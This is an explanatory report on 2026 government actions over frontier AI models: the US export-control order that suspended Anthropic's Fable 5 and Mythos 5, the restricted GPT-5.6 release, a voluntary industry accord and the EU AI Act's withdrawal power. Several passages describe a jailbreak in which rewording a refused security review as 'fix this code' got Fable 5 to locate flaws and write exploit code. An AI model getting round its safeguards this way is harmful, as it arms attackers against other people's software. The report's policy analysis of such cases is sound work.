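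Commerce normally imposes new export controls by publishing a rule, often after a period for public comment. An is-informed letter is much quicker. It is a private notice to one company that a given export now needs a licence, and it takes effect immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

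The letter was so sweeping because of the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a release to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as an export to France. Lutnick required a licence for every destination and every foreign person, wherever located, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

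Formally, Anthropic was subject to a licence requirement but could still serve Americans. The letter also explained how it could apply for a licence.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

This assumes that Anthropic exports something when a user in Paris types a question into a model running on American servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

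Model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave the servers, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly.

Individual outputs are a second possibility. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using other controlled items. A reply that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and it has plainly reached the user. But a rule against exporting such replies would not justify banning every other use of the model unless officials could show that the company's filters did not reliably block them.

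The broadest theory is that access to the model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce would defend this theory by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. On this argument, access alone can give a rival much of what makes the model valuable. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. Congress also wrote the provision on interim controls for emerging technology, which older definitions are likely to fit badly. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported capabilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, and Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible".

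The bureau itself has long taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The treatment of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, also counts against the distillation argument. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of that laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one.

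Congress seems to have doubted the power as well. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau could already do so, although legislators sometimes pass laws to settle a doubt.

Lutnick's licence requirement also went well beyond the regulation his letter cited, which concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries. The requirement applied to a Canadian paralegal as much as to a Chinese intelligence officer. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

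The objections look stronger than the defence, at least for an order this broad. An order limited to dangerous outputs, or to users connected with the listed countries, would have been easier to defend.

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. A future commerce secretary can therefore send a similar letter, and the developer that receives it still will not know whether it is lawful.

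The suspension order was also politically awkward. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted that ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary cooperation, which explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI models. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that the letter to Anthropic created the licensing regime the president had just ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary one.

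### Why a nationality rule shut the models down for everyone

Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship. Blocking foreign internet traffic would not have been enough, because users can disguise their location with cheap software and the deemed-export rule also covered foreigners in American offices.

Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, points out that many companies connect a model to internal tools and automated agents. Prompts sent through these tools come from the customer's system, so Anthropic cannot see whether an American or a foreign national wrote them. Anthropic could have asked its American business customers to certify who uses their tools, but could hardly have collected the answers in one evening.

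The breadth may have been deliberate. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, Lutnick used a law about foreigners to get a shutdown that the law does not directly provide for. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, raises the suspicion that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

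On 26 June Lutnick narrowed the controls by dropping the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption for Anthropic's employees would have been useful from the start. Rozenshtein had warned that such controls might bar the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### Eighteen days to reverse the order

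Switching the models back on was technically simple, but getting permission took much longer. Senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan.

The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic came to prove it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, disagreed, as did the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of various agencies approved them one by one. Another source told Axios that the talks involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue.

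The approval of 26 June was partial. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Lutnick's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not say what had changed.

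Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported that access was back in an article timed at 12:20 pm that day, so the public went without the model for at most about 18 days and 14 hours, roughly fifty times the nine hours between the officials' call and the shutdown. Most of the harm from a mistaken withdrawal would therefore have come from slow reversal. An export-control letter runs "until further notice", so officials have no deadline for finishing their review.

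### Was the order mistaken?

*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 software code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it produced repairs when they wrote "fix this code" instead. The researchers then turned the repairs by hand into scripts that could test them. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses in other people's software. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

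Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, attackers could already get everything the jailbreak gave them from other models.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and concluded that it described ordinary defensive work of the kind programmers need from any AI model. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking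 the best tools away from defenders was dangerous.

On 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members asked for the order's legal justification, its technical basis and the criteria for restoring access, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

The government's evidence is hard to weigh because so little of it is public. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

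Officials can answer the comparison with weaker models by pointing out that GPT-5.5 is not based on a model as capable as Mythos. Fable 5's safeguards hold back abilities that, according to Kahn, made Mythos the first model to complete both simulated attack exercises used by Britain's AI Security Institute. If three plain words get past one safeguard, an official may reasonably fear that a cleverer prompt will get past the others, even if the first breach did no harm. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same kind of threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set.

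Anthropic replies that it had expected small breaches. As a safety margin, it set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it says Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within that margin. Before launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also thinks no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so treating one narrow breach as grounds for withdrawal would stop nearly all new releases.

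CAISI's opinion might have settled the matter, but it is known only through second-hand reports, which differ. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI found Anthropic's first round of changes inadequate. Both reports could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still leave open the particular gap that worried the officials.

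Governments may also have reason to act before the facts are clear. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two tests for controlling a model. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether the model adds to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks the capability test deserves more weight than critics give it, because nobody can "un-export a capability" once it has spread. For example, an attacker who used Fable 5 for one weekend would keep any flaws the model found, even after it was withdrawn.

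This is a good argument for a short pause. It gets weaker with each day of testing that turns up nothing worse, and it does not explain why the officials needed a total shutdown if a filter on one kind of request would have been enough. They eventually accepted roughly that kind of filter. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders.

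The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports another possible motive from one anonymous source, who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic says that officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By that account, Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation for the company's dispute with the Pentagon in February, but Sacks denied that it was.

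If officials' real concern was who had access to Mythos, Anthropic's tests of weaker models were irrelevant. But officials should then have said so, and a list of approved users would have addressed that concern better than a worldwide shutdown. The danger they alleged was that the jailbreak put an exceptional cyber weapon in public hands, and on that point the available evidence suggests that the withdrawal was mistaken.

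### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The right-hand column of this table is a rough attempt to apply those criteria to Amazon's discovery.

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's jailbreak |
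|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the user beyond tools that are already available? | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | For how many different kinds of attack does it work? | Probably low, since it mainly found flaws in code |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns it into an attack? | Middling, since the prompt was trivial but the researchers also worked by hand |
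| Discoverability | How easily can other people obtain it? | High, once the three words were in the press |

Anthropic has not yet explained how to combine the four scores. A company could call this jailbreak minor based on the first two, while an official called it urgent based on the fourth. Using the scale, they would at least have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, which they could have tested in an afternoon by giving the same code to GPT-5.5.

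Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks. These promises do not require Anthropic to withdraw a model when officials ask, or to answer them within a fixed time.

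In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts", so the company does not reject a legal duty.

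## The GPT-5.6 request and the September 2026 accord: why both sides stay informal

The Fable 5 order showed that the US government could force a developer to withdraw a model within hours, but officials soon went back to making requests. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at the government's request. In September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an AI safety accord that has no legal force. Both followed the voluntary approach that Trump had set out in an executive order on 2 June, ten days before his Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 order to Anthropic.

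### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with models before their release. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare a classified benchmark to test models' cybersecurity ability. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

By the same date, officials had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model is covered and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

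The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the order sets no maximum time between that release and a public launch. It also does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find, and it does not mention withdrawing a model already in use. The order creates no legal rights, so a developer cannot sue on the basis of it.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. Officials therefore can't use that section as the legal basis for one. This is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing that Axios described, because another clause preserves powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department claimed to be using one of those powers when it wrote to Anthropic.

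Even a voluntary review was contentious inside the administration. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government much longer to review a model (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*).

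### The request over GPT-5.6

The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, but the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities anyway. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, a CNN report by Gold, says the White House then asked the company to limit the release to a small number of approved partners. Gold's source said both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos.

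The concerns reportedly came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Kundu (2026) adds in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was "not our preferred long term model". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and received feedback on it, and the criteria for approval were unclear.

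CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, handled the review. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, and Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks. The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared for release through a federal review, although no law required OpenAI to wait for clearance.

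OpenAI's own safety framework had not required it to wait either. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. That kept Sol below the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The government therefore obtained through goodwill a restriction that it could not have obtained by holding OpenAI to its published promises. The effect of the request is hard to judge, because OpenAI also cited the limits of its own tests as a reason for the phased release.

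The restriction may have been broader than necessary. It also covered Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Officials could reply that all three new models had improved markedly at cybersecurity tasks in OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a withdrawal request. The government had asked it to limit a release, so customers kept the model they were already using, GPT-5.5, and no business had yet built a product that depended on GPT-5.6. If officials had waited until August and then asked OpenAI to take the model down, agreeing would have hurt the company far more. Asking before release also had the advantage that the public could not misuse the model while the two sides argued.

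OpenAI also had good reason to take the request seriously. The controls on Fable 5 were still in force on 26 June, and when the Commerce Department lifted them four days later, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI would probably have had an order in mind even if officials hadn't mentioned one. First Amendment law addresses when such pressure becomes unlawful coercion.

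OpenAI said it was helping the administration develop "a repeatable process for future model releases". In early July officials were negotiating with several companies over benchmarks, timelines and who should get access to new models at home and abroad, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Stan. By September the administration had a framework but had not published it. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it (ARI, 2026).

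### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named after the term Trump wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The one-page text commits its signatories to four layers of control, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced target dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

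| Layer | What each company promised in September | Target set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
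| External auditor or evaluator | Work with an outsider who independently assesses the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from both the internal team and the outsider | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

None of these layers gives the government a role once a model is in use. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the company decides how to fix whatever the auditor finds, which could mean withdrawing the model, adding a filter or retraining it. A government that wanted a model withdrawn would get less help from this text than from the Seoul commitments, which at least contain a promise not to deploy a model that is too risky.

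Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description because it sets no penalties. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an evaluator whose methods suit it.

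The December dates could make some promises easier to enforce indirectly. Whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December is easier to establish than whether its controls are "robust". If a company advertised an audit that never took place, the FTC would have a clearer deception claim than it would under most voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

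Binding legislation was meanwhile making little progress in the Senate. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill and that its sponsor, Mark Warner of Virginia, had promised to keep pushing for it. Separate talks on a bipartisan bill had also stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce one before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

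### What developers gain from staying informal

An informal arrangement leaves room to negotiate. OpenAI could propose customers, change its safeguards during the talks and plan to add international partners within a week. Anthropic was under a formal order, so it needed a licence for every foreign user and then the approval of several agencies before it could restore Fable 5. OpenAI justified its agreement on these practical grounds, calling it "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

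Informality also keeps commercial and technical details private. OpenAI did not name the partners that received GPT-5.6 first, and the June order promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. The formal order to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg obtained and published it, although formal orders are supposed to be harder to keep secret. A company that has just discovered a way around its safeguards has a better reason than embarrassment to avoid publicity, because the details could help attackers.

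Developers also worry about precedent. OpenAI wrote that government control over access should not become "the long-term default", and it kept the option of refusing next time by calling its agreement a short-term step. This only partly protects the company, because officials who have once persuaded a developer to hold back a model will expect to succeed again. Rivals may also find it harder to refuse what OpenAI accepted.

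Investors probably matter too, though OpenAI did not mention them as a reason. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. A short delay that the company can describe as cooperation is easier to explain to prospective shareholders than an order of unknown length. The same article cited a report that OpenAI was considering delaying its listing until 2027, so even a friendly arrangement left some uncertainty.

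Another motive is distrust of how officials would use a permanent power. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers". An administration that could approve customers might reward its friends, and one that could order withdrawals might punish a company that had displeased it, as some critics suspected had happened with Fable 5.

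Distrust of officials is a poor argument for informality. Officials picked OpenAI's customers without any published criteria, and a well-drafted law could have limited their discretion. Anthropic takes roughly this position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, and after the Fable 5 order the company asked for a process set out in statute. He still signed the September accord, perhaps because signing did not stop him from asking for a law as well.

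### What officials gain

The most obvious attraction for officials is speed. When OpenAI was ready to launch, they still had more than a month left of their 60 days to design the framework. A request let them review the model anyway, whereas a new legal power would have needed an act of Congress. The Fable 5 order shows that officials can also act quickly under an existing power, but only because the Commerce Department was willing to stretch export-control law to cover people using a model on American servers.

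Stretching the law invites legal and political challenges. The order to Anthropic led to a lawsuit and to questions from Congress about its legal basis. OpenAI's agreement gave opponents much less to attack, because there was no published finding that GPT-5.6 was dangerous and no formal decision for a court to overturn. When CNN asked about the request, a White House official said only that the administration continued "to collaborate with frontier AI labs".

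The government also depends on developers for expertise. CAISI needed OpenAI's engineers to answer its questions about GPT-5.6, and the company had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for ways around the model's safeguards. Few agencies could repeat that work in two weeks. The June order suggests a shortage of skilled staff, since it directs the federal personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists. A developer that expects fair treatment will explain its model's weaknesses more readily than one that expects the government to use its answers in an order.

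Finally, informality suits the administration's politics. In the opening of the June order, the administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and in September Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony in May because he had concerns about a similar policy. Officials who wanted stronger review would have had to persuade a president who had nearly rejected voluntary review.

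A request also lets the government put off arguments over which agency is in charge. The June order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, but the White House made the request to OpenAI and a Commerce Department body carried out the review. Gold found AI companies confused about who was directing policy. This confusion does little harm when everyone agrees, but in an emergency a developer could receive different requests from two offices and reasonably ask which to follow.

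### A model of agreement under threat

Economists have studied similar bargains in environmental policy, where governments often ask polluters to cut emissions voluntarily while keeping the option to legislate. In a well-known model from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), a regulator proposes a voluntary measure to a firm. If the firm accepts, it pays for the measure and avoids legislation. If it refuses, the legislature may impose its own measure or do nothing.

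The firm therefore compares a certain cost with an uncertain one, and accepts if

**V ≤ r·M**

where V is the cost to the firm of the voluntary measure, M the cost of the mandatory measure, and r the probability that the mandatory measure follows a refusal. The regulator makes a similar comparison. It prefers the voluntary measure if its benefits, after costs, are at least r times those of the mandatory one.

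Both sides can gain because voluntary measures tend to cost less. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, cite firms' greater flexibility and lower administrative costs. A firm that would spend $10m to meet a rigid rule might achieve the same reduction in pollution for $6m by its own method, leaving $4m of savings for the two sides to bargain over.

However, r also limits what a regulator can ask for. If M is $100m and the firm thinks a law has a 10% chance of passing, it will accept no measure that costs more than $10m. The regulator may settle for that because the likely alternative is no measure at all, so an agreement can benefit both parties and still do little for the public.

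The model also applies to a request over an AI model, except that the threat is more often an order than new legislation. Suppose limiting GPT-5.6 to a few customers cost OpenAI $60m in lost sales and an order would have cost it $400m (both figures are invented). OpenAI should agree if it puts the chance of an order at 60/400 = 15% or more.

Before 12 June, OpenAI might have put the chance at 5%. Agreeing would have been worth at most 0.05 × $400m = $20m, so it would have refused. After watching the Commerce Department act within hours of Anthropic's refusal, it might have put the chance at 50%, making agreement worth up to $200m. On these numbers, the order against Anthropic let officials ask OpenAI to bear ten times the cost, without anyone having to threaten it.

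The same reasoning helps to explain why Anthropic refused when officials asked it to take Fable 5 down. The threat of an order was strong, but officials offered no cheaper terms for cooperating, and the order that followed had the same result. If complying with the request or the order would have cost $400m either way, V equals M, and accepting the request makes sense only if an order is certain.

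In practice, a voluntary withdrawal might have been cheaper, because Anthropic could have restored the model without waiting for agencies to lift a formal control. If that had halved the cost to $200m, the company should have agreed if it put the chance of an order above 50%. It may have thought an order was less likely than that, or hoped to persuade officials before the deadline. It also thought that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a bad precedent for the industry, and that harm would have raised V well above the lost sales. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had quickly granted a much cheaper request to cut off a single customer, as this cost model would predict.

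The GPT-5.6 case is at best suggestive evidence for the model. OpenAI would also have agreed if it shared the officials' worries, or simply wanted good relations with an administration it hoped would help shape future rules. Altman praised the officials for "doing a good job in a very difficult situation", which fits any of these explanations.

### Why the accord asks for so little

The accord is harder for the model to explain, because there was little threat of a binding law behind it. Two weeks earlier Rand Paul, a Republican senator, had blocked another bill, which would have required developers to build an emergency shutdown into advanced models, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Its sponsor, John Kennedy, had sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can defeat, so the objection does not show that most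 senators opposed the bill. But with bipartisan talks stalled and the president against regulation, a binding law in 2026 looked unlikely.

Signing did not remove whatever threat of legislation existed, either. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so a signatory could only hope to make legislation less likely or less strict. If a binding law would cost a company $1bn and the accord costs it $20m, the accord pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that law by two percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough for a company that had already planned most of the controls, because signing would add less to its costs.

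Each company also had some incentive to let others do the work, since the whole industry benefits when legislation becomes less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled this problem for an industry facing a possible emissions tax and found that some firms still have an incentive to take part even though others gain without doing so. Their result fits an accord with six signatories, although some of those who attended without signing may have had other reasons. The chipmaker AMD, for example, needs controls on a frontier model much less than OpenAI does.

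In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) suggests that voluntary environmental agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones, rewarding firms with publicity and modest technical help. Earlier economists had treated such agreements as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation.

His account seems to explain the accord better than the threat of legislation does. The president who asked the companies to sign was himself an obstacle to the law that might have frightened them into promising more. The signatories got a White House ceremony and a document that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said "should give people more confidence" in the technology. The GPT-5.6 request, by contrast, was backed by a recent order and led to a real but brief restriction.

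The threat of legislation grew after the November elections. Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. A group of business leaders called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If the economic model is right, the companies should now be willing to make stricter promises than they did in September.

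The December target dates are a small step in that direction, but officials might have set them whatever the election result. The threat is also limited because Democrats would still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The administration's own Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027, shortly after the new Congress takes office.

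### Who gains from informality, and who cannot see in

Critics from left and right object that informal arrangements favour the companies that take part in them. Signatories of the September letter that ARI organised ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to the Center for American Progress, a liberal one. They warned that a framework shared only with the largest developers could entrench those developers' models and disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. Small companies cannot prepare for criteria they do not know, and they have fewer people to send to Washington when officials have questions.

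Informality also affects customers. The partners on OpenAI's list had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else. That could give a security firm that sells software audits a useful head start over a competitor that officials had not approved or that OpenAI had never listed. The competitor would get no written explanation and would have no decision to appeal.

The government also treated the two leading developers unevenly. Officials thought GPT-5.6 was comparable to Mythos, yet OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order. There were defensible reasons for the difference. Fable 5 was already public, officials had a specific jailbreak to point to, and Anthropic had first declined a request. But without written criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted for those reasons or because of personal relations. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety,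 told CNN that the government's approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He accepted that the government should be able to recall dangerous models if it acts transparently and fairly.

Defenders of informality can answer that formal rules favour large companies too. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat". Compulsory audits and licences would burden a start-up more than they would Google. The voluntary review also covers only the most capable models, which few small companies make.

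This reply has some force against a broad licensing system but less against a duty limited to frontier models, which would spare small companies for the same reason the voluntary review does. It also doesn't explain why the criteria must be secret. A small developer would be better off with a published rule it can plan for than with a confidential one its larger competitors helped to write.

There is a better case for keeping the tests themselves secret. If developers knew the questions in a cybersecurity benchmark, they could train a model to do badly on them, and details of an unfixed jailbreak would help criminals. ARI and the other signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. They seem right to ask for the framework's standards, requirements and structure, which officials could publish without revealing the test questions.

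Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Outside experts could examine the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 order, but neither side has explained what the "many changes" to GPT-5.6 were or which risks they reduced. People outside the talks therefore cannot tell whether the 13 days prevented serious attacks or needlessly kept a useful tool from people who defend computer networks.

Some critics want binding rules instead of better voluntary ones. A week after the letter to Trump, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, government-set safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. Such rules would help officials base a withdrawal request on evidence the developer had not selected. But the developer would not have to comply unless the government also had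 a separate power to order a withdrawal.

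## Europe: the AI Act's withdrawal power and Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to seek the withdrawal of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and to fine a company that does not comply. By early December it had not publicly used that power. Italy's data-protection authority had already issued orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek under an older law. OpenAI complied within about a day in 2023, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek replied in 2025 that European law did not apply to it.

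### A request with a fine attached

The AI Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" three kinds of measure from a provider where they are "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the representative that a foreign provider must appoint in the EU
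- measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one
- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it also disables copies that customers already have. Withdrawal and recall have much the same effect on a hosted model because customers hold no copies.

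On a literal reading, the Act requires an evaluation only for risk-reduction measures, so the Commission could arguably request a withdrawal without having tested the model. A developer would object that demanding a full withdrawal should require at least as much evidence as demanding a new filter. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, but no court has ruled on this.

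Before making a request, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. During it, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. For example, if officials feared that a model helps attackers break into hospital networks, its developer could offer to block prompts seeking that help from everyone except vetted security firms. Once the Commission had made that offer binding, the developer could no longer drop it by publishing a new policy, which is how Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

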